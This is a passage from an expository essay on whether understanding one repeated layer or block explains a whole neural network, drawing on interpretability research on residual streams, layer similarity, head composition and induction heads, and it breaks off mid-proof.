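# Does understanding one repeated block let us understand a network built from its copies?

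## What is repeated, and what it would mean to understand it

Engineers build most large neural networks by repeating a part. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is a stack of layers that share one design. A convolutional network, long the standard type for images, applies the same small filter at every position of a picture. Some neuroscientists think the cerebral cortex also repeats a part, the cortical column, which is a vertical group of neurons that runs through the layers of the cortex. Here, *unit* means any such part, whether a layer, a piece of a layer or a column. Studying one unit thoroughly and applying the results to the others might take less work than studying the whole network, but researchers disagree about how far this approach works.

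The transformer makes the idea look reasonable because the code for its layer is short. Karpathy's *microgpt.py* (2026) implements and trains a complete language model in one short file of plain Python. The layer takes up a few dozen lines inside a loop that runs once per layer, and each pass loads that layer's own six matrices of numbers. This toy model, which learns to invent first names, has one layer, while GPT-3, published by OpenAI in 2020, has 96. A programmer can go from 1 layer to 96 by changing one setting, without changing the layer's code.

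Yet nobody can tell what a large model will do by reading those lines or the numbers that training puts into them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that years after a model is trained, its developers and users still find capabilities they had not known about. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms fully. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

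The parts themselves may be readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that outsiders cannot tell whether such findings hold for laboratory models with unpublished architectures. Even if they do, we would have something like a dictionary of parts and would still not know how the parts together produce the model's behaviour.

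### One layer, step by step

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and in the GPT-2 family it adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, these vectors have 768 entries. Every layer computes something from the vector at each position and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a matrix turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to predict the next token.

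A layer has two steps, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In RStudio's *GPT-2 from scratch with torch* (2023) the whole layer comes down to two lines of code. Write $h_i$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $i$, at all positions, and those two lines become

$$a_i = \text{Attn}_i(\text{norm}(h_i)), \qquad m_i = \text{MLP}_i(\text{norm}(h_i + a_i)),$$

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + a_i + m_i = h_i + F_i(h_i).$$

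Here "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and $F_i$ is everything layer $i$ contributes. The plus sign matters because it means each layer updates its input rather than replacing it.

The attention step consists of several *attention heads*, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which work in parallel and whose outputs add up. A head moves information between tokens. For the position $t$ that it is updating, it compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from each position $s$ up to and including $t$. It then turns the resulting scores into weights $A_{ts}$ that are positive and sum to one. With $x_s$ for the rescaled residual stream at position $s$, the head adds

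$$W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_V\, x_s$$

to the stream at position $t$. The matrix $W_V$ picks out what to carry from the source, and $W_O$ determines how it lands at the destination. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this job come apart: the weights $A_{ts}$ settle where the information comes from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what moves.

The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the result back to 768.

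If one follows the formula through all $L$ layers, the final state is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1}).$$

The contributions in this sum are separate in one respect, since whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. But $h_1$ contains the output of the previous layer, so the term $F_1(h_1)$ is $F_1(h_0 + F_0(h_0))$. Someone who knew the function $F_1$ perfectly would still need to know $F_0$ to work out what $F_1$ contributes to a given sentence. Much of the disagreement about repeated units is about how large this dependence is in practice.

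### How researchers test what a component does

Most of the evidence about trained networks comes from two kinds of experiment. In *ablation*, the experimenter removes or overwrites a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and observes the effect on the model's answer. *Activation patching* is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Ablating the same component could spoil the answer for other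 reasons, for example because the component also carried the information that the sentence is in English.

Pasting an activation from a run that gives the right answer into a run that does not tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether it is *necessary*. If two components can each produce the answer alone, disabling either one leaves the answer unchanged, and someone testing the network one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

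This is a practical worry for networks made of copies. Language models contain "backup heads", which do little in a normal run but take over when an experimenter disables another head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the original head looked less than a third as important as it was. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompt used to produce it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that using a different metric or method of corrupting the prompt can lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

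### Three senses of "copy"

The twelve layers of GPT-2 small are copies in the sense of *same design*. They have the same architecture and run the same code, but training gives each of them its own numbers. Khan (2024), in *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2*, works out how many:

| Part of the layer | One layer | Twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two normalisations | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Attention | 2,362,368 | 28,348,416 |
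| MLP | 4,722,432 | 56,669,184 |
| Total | 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |

With vectors of length $D = 768$, one layer has $12D^2 + 13D$ learned numbers. The entire model has 124,439,808, of which the repeated layers hold about 68 per cent. Nearly all the rest are in the table that assigns a vector to each token. Two lines of code describe what the layers have in common, but someone who understood every number in one layer would still have 77,966,592 numbers to understand in the other eleven.

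If the designers had used one set of numbers for all twelve layers, that remainder would be zero, and the layers would have the *same weights*. A looped transformer, which passes its state through the same layers several times, reuses weights in this way, and so does convolution. A three-by-three filter on a greyscale image has nine weights, and the network uses those nine at every position. An ordinary transformer also reuses weights, but along the text rather than across layers, because each layer applies the same matrices at every token position. Only the input differs between copies, though it can differ a great deal.

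*Same role* is the loosest of the three senses. Training can give two components the same function even though their numbers differ and nobody planned it. In a small one-layer model with 12 attention heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 were largely copying heads, which raise the probability that a token they attend to will also come next. They based this on a summary statistic of each head's matrices, which they consider strong evidence but not proof. Whether two heads share a role also depends on how finely we describe it. Some of these heads partly specialised in words that the model splits into two tokens when they start a paragraph, completing "R" with "alph" after an earlier "Ralph". They share a role with the other copying heads if we describe it as "copies tokens", but not if we describe it more narrowly.

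Researchers who claim that cortical columns are alike mainly mean that the columns share a design, with similar cell types wired in a similar pattern. In bolder versions of the claim, the columns also share a role. Neither version requires two columns to have identical synaptic strengths.

Repetition in one of the three senses doesn't guarantee repetition in another. Twelve layers with different parameters might still do nearly the same job, in which case the 78 million further parameters would matter less than they seem to. One set of parameters might also do quite different things on different inputs. We can count parameters to see how much an account of one unit leaves unspecified, but we need experiments to find out how much of that makes a difference.

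### Three grades of understanding

"Understanding the whole" is ambiguous too. At its most modest, it means having a *description* of what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues came close to a complete one for transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP. They showed that such a model amounts to a set of tables. One records which token tends to follow which, and each head adds tables that record how an earlier token changes the odds of the next one. The algorithm is then clear, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one of these tables has some 2.5 billion entries, and they concede that this is far too much for anyone to hold in mind. A description can also leave out the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, which shows the content of a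 state but not yet how the model produced it.

A higher grade is *prediction*, which means saying in advance how the network will respond to a new input, or to an intervention such as a patch. Anyone who has the weights can predict the output by running the model, so the prediction has to come from the account instead. For example, a head in the one-layer models stores information in two separate tables, one linking the earlier token to the present token and one linking the earlier token to the next. So a head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the models' weights.

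The most demanding grade of understanding is a *guarantee* that some property holds for all inputs. Testing cannot provide one, because GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about $10^{4814}$ full-length texts. A proof can, and a few proofs are easy. For example, in a GPT model no attention head takes information from a later token, and the MLP takes none from any other token. A single layer therefore cannot carry information backwards through the text, and neither can any number of layers. This argument about one layer settles a question about the whole stack, whatever weights training produces, but it doesn't let us predict what the model will write.

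Guarantees about learned behaviour are much harder to obtain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, but with great difficulty. The paper describes comparable proofs for large general systems as well beyond current methods.

There are three main views on how far understanding one unit helps us understand the whole network. The first is that the units mostly repeat a single kind of small step, so what is true of one is roughly true of the others and of the whole stack. The second is that the computations worth explaining arise only when several units combine, so an account of one unit will miss them. The third is that knowledge of one unit carries over to the whole only if we also know a rule for how the copies combine, and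 only for the properties the rule covers.

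## The view that layers repeat one kind of small step

Researchers long thought that each layer of a deep network builds more abstract features out of the previous layer's, from edges to shapes to objects. If so, understanding one layer tells us little about the next. Experiments on residual networks, or ResNets, cast doubt on this view. ResNets are the image networks that introduced the form $h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$ before transformers adopted it. They repeat a *block*, a few convolutions whose result the network adds to the block's input. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a trained 54-block ResNet. Accuracy hardly changed, except when they deleted one of the few blocks that change the image's resolution. When they deleted any one layer from VGG, an older design without the addition,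 accuracy fell to chance.

On the ladder picture the ResNet should have failed too, because the block after the gap receives features of the wrong level. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive blocks work on the same features. The first block of a group makes a rough estimate and the others improve it. If feature $i$ is heading for the value $A_i$ on a given image, and $a_i^k$ is its value after block $k$, their condition is that the estimates are right on average:

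$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0.$$

They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer ResNet. In the first three of its four groups, the average error stayed close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block, but the last group's estimates were too low. This is suggestive at best, because blocks that added random noise would also leave the average unchanged, and the distance to the end point of a random walk also shrinks as the walk nears its end.

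### Why training pushes every layer downhill

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the view a derivation. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction is, when the network's final classifier reads the state $h$. With $L$ layers, the final state is $h_L = h_{L-1} + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$. If that last addition is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

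$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}) + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1}) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{L-1}).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the product is negative when the layer's addition points at least partly the other way. But $h_{L-1}$ is itself an earlier state plus a small addition, and we can expand again, and so on back to layer $i$:

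$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_j).$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, and one way to do that is to make the terms of the sum negative. Each layer contributes one term, always of the same form, so training pushes every layer to move the state in a direction that lowers the loss. This resembles gradient descent, the method that trains the weights, except that here the state changes and the weights stay fixed. A layer cannot compute the gradient when the model is in use, because the right answer isn't available. Instead, its weights encode a learned estimate of which direction usually lowers the loss.

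A block's addition can follow the negative gradient only loosely. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's addition and the gradient in four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The cosine was negative for every block, and more so for the later ones, as the derivation predicts. But in the last block of a 110-layer ResNet it was only about −0.1, an angle of 96 degrees. About 99 per cent of the addition's squared length then lies in directions that leave the loss unchanged to first order. The derivation doesn't constrain that part, so it could be quite different in two layers.

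The blocks also behaved differently from one another. In two of the four designs, the first few blocks changed the state drastically, adding vectors up to twice as long as the state, and deleting those blocks ruined the network's performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks mostly learn new representations and later ones refine them.

If the later blocks all refine in the same way, they should be able to use the same weights. The same team tested this in a 110-layer ResNet by sharing weights among all the blocks from the fifth onwards within each of its three groups. With sharing alone, the network did worse on new images than an ordinary 38-layer ResNet with about as many parameters, and applying one operation repeatedly made the activations explode at the start of training. Giving each repetition its own normalisation, a few numbers that rescale the state, helped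 most. Test error on CIFAR-10 was then 6.62 per cent, against 6.99 for the 38-layer network and 6.13 for the unshared 110-layer one, which has three times the parameters. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the network with separate normalisation was slightly worse than the 38-layer one. So the blocks can share most of their weights with some loss of accuracy, provided that each repetition has its own normalisation.

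### Many shallow networks in one

Veit and colleagues explained their deletion results differently. Because each block adds to its input, information can pass through the block's $F$ or go round it. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ routes from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of these routes, but the network can still use the rest, much as an *ensemble*, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, can still work after losing some members.

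In the 54-block network, nearly all of the training signal came through short routes of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all routes. Veit and colleagues then trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each training step. Its error was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for a network trained with all blocks active, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) put ten residual functions side by side in each block. They all receive the same input, so none can build on another in that block. With 14 layers this network had an error of 6.42 per cent, while two 110-layer ResNets with as many parameters had errors of 6.37 and 6.61 per cent. Much of the long chain could apparently run in parallel, though not all of it, since an 8-layer version had an error of 7.37 per cent.

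Still, the routes are not separate models, because they run through the same blocks. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, replaced the analogy with a formula. If we multiply every layer's addition by a number $\lambda$ and expand in powers of $\lambda$, the final state is

$$h_L = h_0 + \lambda \sum_{i} F_i(h_0) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(h_0)\,F_i(h_0) + O(\lambda^3).$$

The first sum applies each layer to the original input, without the effects of the other layers. It doesn't depend on the layers' order, and someone who knew each layer separately could compute it. The second sum, where $F_j'$ is the derivative of $F_j$, measures how an earlier layer's addition changes what a later layer adds. A 12-layer network has 12 terms in the first sum and 66 in the second, and a 96-layer network has 96 and 4,560.

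Interactions between layers can still matter in a very deep network, even when each step is very small. If $\lambda$ shrinks as $1/L$, the first sum keeps roughly the same size as the network deepens, but so does the second, because the number of pairs grows as $L^2$. Treating layers as separate contributors is therefore a first approximation that extra depth alone doesn't improve.

### From images to language models

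Researchers extended the refinement view to transformers with tools that turn the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a next-token prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) treats each layer as a small update to that prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens produced interpretable predictions before layer 21, whereas an older tool, the logit lens, did not. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024), Brothers, Tien and colleagues found that the state follows a path of decreasing loss through the layers of a language model, as the Taylor argument would lead us to expect.

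A bolder claim is that every layer contributes equally. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted a straight-line prediction of the next token to the state after each layer and recorded the share of the variation that the fit left unexplained. In models from GPT-1 to Llama 3, each layer multiplied this share by about the same factor, with correlations of −0.983 or stronger between layer number and the logarithm of the share. But the fit predicts the token's index, its place in the vocabulary list, which has little to do with its meaning. In GPT-1 the factor is 0.993 per layer, so the unexplained share after the twelfth and last layer is only about 7 per cent lower than after the first. The fit captures little of the model's prediction, and the actual output could improve much less evenly from layer to layer.

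### Inverse depth scaling

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest quantitative case for this view. It distinguishes three ways a network could use its depth. *Compositional assembly* is the ladder view, in which each layer adds a new level of abstraction. In *procedural assembly*, the layers are successive steps along one smooth path, and a deeper network takes smaller steps. In *ensemble averaging*, each layer produces its own noisy estimate of the whole transformation, and the errors partly cancel when the network adds the estimates.

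To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues ran 4,800 web documents, about two million tokens, through Pythia-410m, an open language model with 24 layers, and measured the angle between the states before and after each layer. The first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, while the layers between turned it by similar, smaller angles of around 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The rest hardly changed in the middle layers, and those the team inspected were the first tokens of their documents. On the ladder picture, many easy tokens should finish early, and a deeper model should keep a shallower one's early steps and add new ones after them. Instead, across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn per middle layer shrank roughly in proportion to $1/L$. The team therefore rules out compositional assembly for most layers and most tokens.

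A second comparison, between the additions of neighbouring layers, bears on the choice between the other two regimes. On a smooth path, these additions should point in nearly the same direction, but they were only weakly correlated.

They also looked at how loss depends on depth, using 203 results from the models of DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which varied model size and training data. They fitted

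$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \mathcal{L}_0,$$

where $m$ is the length of the residual-stream vector, $D$ the number of training tokens and $\mathcal{L}_0$ the loss that no model can avoid. The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ came out at $1.2 \pm 0.3$, or $1.1 \pm 0.2$ if one leaves the first and last layers out of the count. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that is due to limited depth. The fit is good, with an average error of 0.4 per cent, although it leaves out the 40 results with the highest loss, most of which lie off the curve.

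Averaging predicts that loss falls with depth $L$ as $1/L$, an exponent of 1. Each of the $L$ layers supplies about $1/L$ of the transformation, with an error of similar size. Independent errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total error is about $\sqrt{L} \cdot 1/L = 1/\sqrt{L}$. Near its minimum the loss grows as the square of the error, which gives $1/L$. If the layers follow a smooth path, the error comes from taking finite steps and is about $1/L^2$ per layer. The same reasoning then gives a total error of about $L^{-3/2}$ and a loss that falls as $L^{-3}$.

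Liu and colleagues tested this arithmetic on small artificial networks, in which "students" of 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate a "teacher" of 128 layers. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so that its path was smooth, the students' exponent rose to about 3 over training. When the teacher's layers had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the students' states showed the same pattern of angles as the states of language models. Based on this evidence, they classify most layers of language models as doing ensemble averaging.

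The assignment is plausible, but the exponent doesn't reliably separate the two regimes. Students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training. When the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked, these students trained so slowly that they did not converge within the compute budget. Next-token predictions are often peaked, so a language model that follows a smooth path might look like it is averaging if its training is incomplete. The angle between neighbouring additions doesn't reliably separate the regimes either, because it stayed far from zero even in students of the smooth teacher. Liu and colleagues concede that they cannot exclude other mechanisms with the same signature.

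Even if layers work by averaging, so that every layer attempts the same thing, someone who studies only one layer may mostly be describing its noise. If neighbouring layers' additions are nearly at right angles, the part they share must be small compared with the part specific to each. Summing 22 middle layers improves the ratio of shared part to noise by a factor of $\sqrt{22}$, or nearly five, but a single layer has none of that improvement.

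The errors may not be independent, either. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer just added. The cosines between neighbouring layers' contributions form two clusters, one of them below −0.1, whereas unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have cosines very close to zero. This fits the idea of refinement better than the idea of independent votes. It also means that explaining a correcting layer requires knowing what it corrects.

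### What the view predicts, and what it leaves open

If layers repeat one kind of small step, then swapping two neighbouring layers or removing one should do little harm, and running a layer an extra time should help, or at least not hurt much. The predictions about swapping and removal largely hold for ResNets. When Jastrzębski and colleagues ran a last block 20 extra times, with its output scaled down, accuracy on borderline images rose. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, counts self-repair as further support. In self-repair, later layers make up for damage to earlier ones, as backup heads do in language models.

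None of this requires the layers to have the same weights or establishes that they do the same job. Removing a layer that handled only chess notation would also do little damage on average. Two layers can each turn the state by 26 degrees while one adds the grammatical number of a noun and the other adds the name of a city. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements characterise layers statistically and cannot reveal what any layer does. They fall back on the claim that layers form functional groups, with averaging inside each group. As an illustration, they corrupted the landmark's name in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and used activation patching to see which single states in Pythia-12B would bring back "Seattle". They found two groups of layers, an earlier one at the landmark's tokens and a later one at "downtown". The test gave no usable result on five smaller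 Pythia models because they barely predicted "Seattle" even from the intact prompt.

### Alike in statistics, different in content?

Supporters of the view can answer this objection by measuring how a layer responds to its input, which is closer to its function than the size of its addition. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of any small change in the layer's input on what it adds. A standard decomposition of this matrix gives the input directions to which the layer responds most strongly and the output directions in which it responds. In more than 30 language models, the leading directions of one layer largely matched those of others. This match was absent in untrained models, grew during training and was strongest between neighbouring layers.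 Models with a closer match scored higher on benchmarks. *Residual Alignment* (2024) reports that the same effect occurs in ResNets but disappears without the connections that carry a block's input past the block.

So layers share more than the length of their steps. But Aubry and colleagues compare only the leading directions of the layers' Jacobians (the top ten in some measurements), and a Jacobian describes only how a layer responds to small changes around one particular input. Two layers' Jacobians could agree in these directions even if the layers add different information.

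A more direct reply is to replace several layers with one and see whether the network still works. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, did this with a 12-layer version of DINOv2, an image transformer. They divided the stack into a few phases, each a run of layers with similar states, and trained one new layer per phase to replace the whole run by being applied repeatedly. The replacement had to reproduce the original's state after every layer, including the last. It kept 96 per cent of the original's image-classification accuracy with two such layers and 98 per cent with three. The original network stayed accurate when they swapped its layers within a phase, but failed when they swapped layers between phases.

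This is the best evidence that similar layers can have similar functions, but it also shows the view's limits. The replacement layers are newly trained, so the experiment shows that one set of weights can do several layers' work, but not that the original layers all did the same thing. Each replacement also receives a learned signal for the layer it is standing in for, so its step varies slightly from one layer to the next. On a harder task, labelling every pixel of a scene, three replacement layers scored 43.0, compared with 47.5 for the original. Untrained networks were even easier to imitate than trained ones, which suggests that part of the similarity comes from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned. As *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out, the replacement still needs several distinct layers, so the experiment leaves open whether a single layer could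 serve for the full depth.

In this version of the view, one layer is a fair sample of its phase. But to find the phases, Jacobs and colleagues had to compare the states at every pair of layers, so choosing the sample required examining the whole network first.

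## The view that the combination does the work

If the second view is right, someone who learned everything about one representative layer would still miss the computations we most want to explain.

The general idea comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a few simple laws, which physicists know well, but denied that anyone can start from those laws and work out how large collections of particles will behave.

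The essay's first example is ammonia. Its molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The nitrogen can pass through the base by a quantum effect, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has seen the much heavier phosphorus trifluoride invert at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule, with some 40 atoms, never does. The laws governing all four molecules are symmetric between left and right, but the larger molecules stay as they are. A physicist who knew only the laws would have trouble predicting at what size this change begins. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had every law they needed.

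AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) applies similar reasoning to neural networks. It argues that complex systems have properties that a smaller number of identical components would lack, so researchers should study patterns across many neurons instead of single parts. It notes that models often behave much the same after losing whole layers, and infers that the organisation matters more than the components. This inference is shaky, because supporters of the first view explain the same result by saying that the layers do similar work. Anderson also reached a milder conclusion, that building a system up from its parts may be "all but impossible" but taking it apart can be fruitful, and that there may be no useful parallel between the simplest physical cases and truly complex ones.

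So the analogy doesn't settle anything about transformers. For that we need a network in which we can follow the combination exactly.

### Counting paths

Elhage and colleagues got such a network by leaving out the MLPs. They also set aside normalisation. Suppose we run an attention-only transformer on a text, record its attention weights and then hold them fixed. Each head is now a linear operation. Write $H_1$ for the sum of all the heads in the first layer and $H_2$ for the sum in the second. Each layer adds its heads' output to its input, so the scores for the next token are

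$$W_U(1+H_2)(1+H_1)W_E = W_UW_E + W_U(H_1+H_2)W_E + W_UH_2H_1W_E,$$

applied to the tokens of the text. $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns the final state into scores. Elhage and colleagues call this the *path expansion*, because every term on the right is a route from input to output.

With 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer, since it can go through any one of the heads or bypass them all. Two layers therefore give $13^2 = 169$ paths. One bypasses the heads in both layers, 24 go through one head and 144 go through two. Twelve layers give $13^{12}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, and roughly three-quarters of these go through a head in at least eleven of the twelve layers. If all paths mattered equally, studying heads one at a time would cover almost none of what the network does.

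The paths don't matter equally. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a small two-layer model by running it several times with the attention weights fixed. In one run they saved each head's output but added zero to the stream instead, which left only the direct path. In the next they added the saved outputs, which had been computed without input from other heads, and this restored the one-head paths. The difference between that run and the full model gave the contribution of the two-head paths, which was small even for all of them together. Most of what the heads contributed came from one-head paths, especially those through the second layer. The team suspected that two-head paths matter more in larger models, but in this model the huge number of possible paths was a poor guide to how it worked.

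However, fixing the attention weights hides how they are computed, and in the second layer that computation can depend on the first layer.

### Three ways to combine two heads

A later head reads the residual stream three times, to compute its queries, its keys and its values. An earlier head's output can enter at any of these points. In the terms that *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) takes over from Elhage and colleagues:

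| Type | The earlier head's output affects | Effect on the later head |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the query | changes what it looks for |
| K-composition | the key | changes which positions match |
| V-composition | the value | changes what it carries |

V-composition is the simplest to understand, because two heads combined this way act like an additional head. If each of them attends to the previous token, the pair carries information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call the result a *virtual attention head*. We can compute its attention pattern by multiplying the two heads' patterns, and its effect by multiplying their $W_OW_V$ matrices. Virtual heads are the two-head paths that mattered little in the small model.

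Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head. The score that decides how strongly position $t$ attends to position $s$ is

$$x_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_s,$$

where $x_t$ and $x_s$ already contain whatever the first layer added. If we multiply this out for one second-layer head, we again get 169 terms. One doesn't involve the first layer, 12 involve it only through the query, 12 only through the key, and 144 through both. The head then turns its scores into attention weights with a nonlinear function, the softmax. After that step, we can no longer split the result into separate contributions.

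K-composition was the type that mattered in the small model. Elhage and colleagues first reported this with a diagram that contained an error because of a bug in their software. The corrected diagram shows more composition, but the main finding is still that several second-layer heads build their keys from the output of one first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token.

### How an induction head works

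Those second-layer heads are *induction heads*, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, if the text is starting to repeat itself after the tokens A B C A, where each letter stands for any token, the next token should be B.

The earlier head, usually called a previous-token head, works at every position. It attends one step back and adds a record of the token it finds there:

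| Position | Token | What the earlier head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" |

The later head now has to predict what follows the A at position 4. It computes its query from that A and its keys from the records that the earlier head added, so the query matches the key at position 2, "preceded by A". The head attends to position 2, reads the token B and raises B's score. When nothing matches, induction heads in the small model attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

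Neither head can do this alone. At position 4, the earlier head retrieves C, which does not help predict B. Without the earlier head, the later head's keys would describe only the tokens themselves, so a query for A would match position 1 and the head would copy A. The later head could instead favour earlier tokens that often follow A in the training data, as the copying heads of a one-layer model do. But that works only if the pattern was common in training, whereas an induction head can use a pattern that is new to it. Elhage and colleagues checked this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right positions.

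This mechanism also explains why the two-head paths seemed unimportant. The information about B goes straight from B's vector through the later head to the output, so the path expansion counts it as a one-head path. The earlier head only helps determine where the later head attends. When the experimenters fixed the attention weights, they preserved the earlier head's effect on those weights, so their test couldn't measure how much the later head depends on the earlier one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the test doesn't measure Q- and K-composition.

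Measuring sensitivity can mislead in a similar way. When an induction head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a slight change to a key barely alters its attention weights. A method that uses gradients to assign credit would then give little credit to the A before B, although the head attends to B only because of that A.

There is a good case for the second view here. We can fully describe what the earlier head does by saying that it attends to the previous token and copies it forward, without mentioning repeated patterns. The head helps with repeated patterns only because a later head uses its output as a key, so we couldn't learn what it is for by studying it alone.

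The same behaviour appears in many other models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training. It defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score. (Heads that pass this test can still differ in other ways.) Early in training, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly. Induction heads formed, and at the same time the models became much better at *in-context learning*, measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. One-layer models didn't go through this change, so watching only a one-layer model train would have given no reason to expect it.

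Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models and found that in-context learning fell sharply. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational, and they present it as preliminary support for the idea that these heads account for most in-context learning there.

### Why one layer is not enough

The fact that one-layer models didn't learn induction heads leaves open whether they could. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that they can't unless they are very large. The task is to output, for each token in a sequence, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. If a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of precision per number, then to solve the task on sequences of length $n$ it needs

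$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, and she can send him only one message. Her message must let him recover any bit he might want, so it has to distinguish all $2^k$ possible strings, which takes at least $k$ bits.

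Now suppose that Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second. They build a sequence in which a marker from Bob precedes each of Alice's bits. The marker is "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?":

$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?\;\mathbf{0}\;\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?$$

Alice's bits are in bold. To solve the induction task at the last position, the transformer must output the token that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

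At that position, a head computes a weighted average over the whole sequence. We can split it into Alice's tokens and the rest:

$$\frac{N_A + N_B}{Z_A + Z_B}.$$

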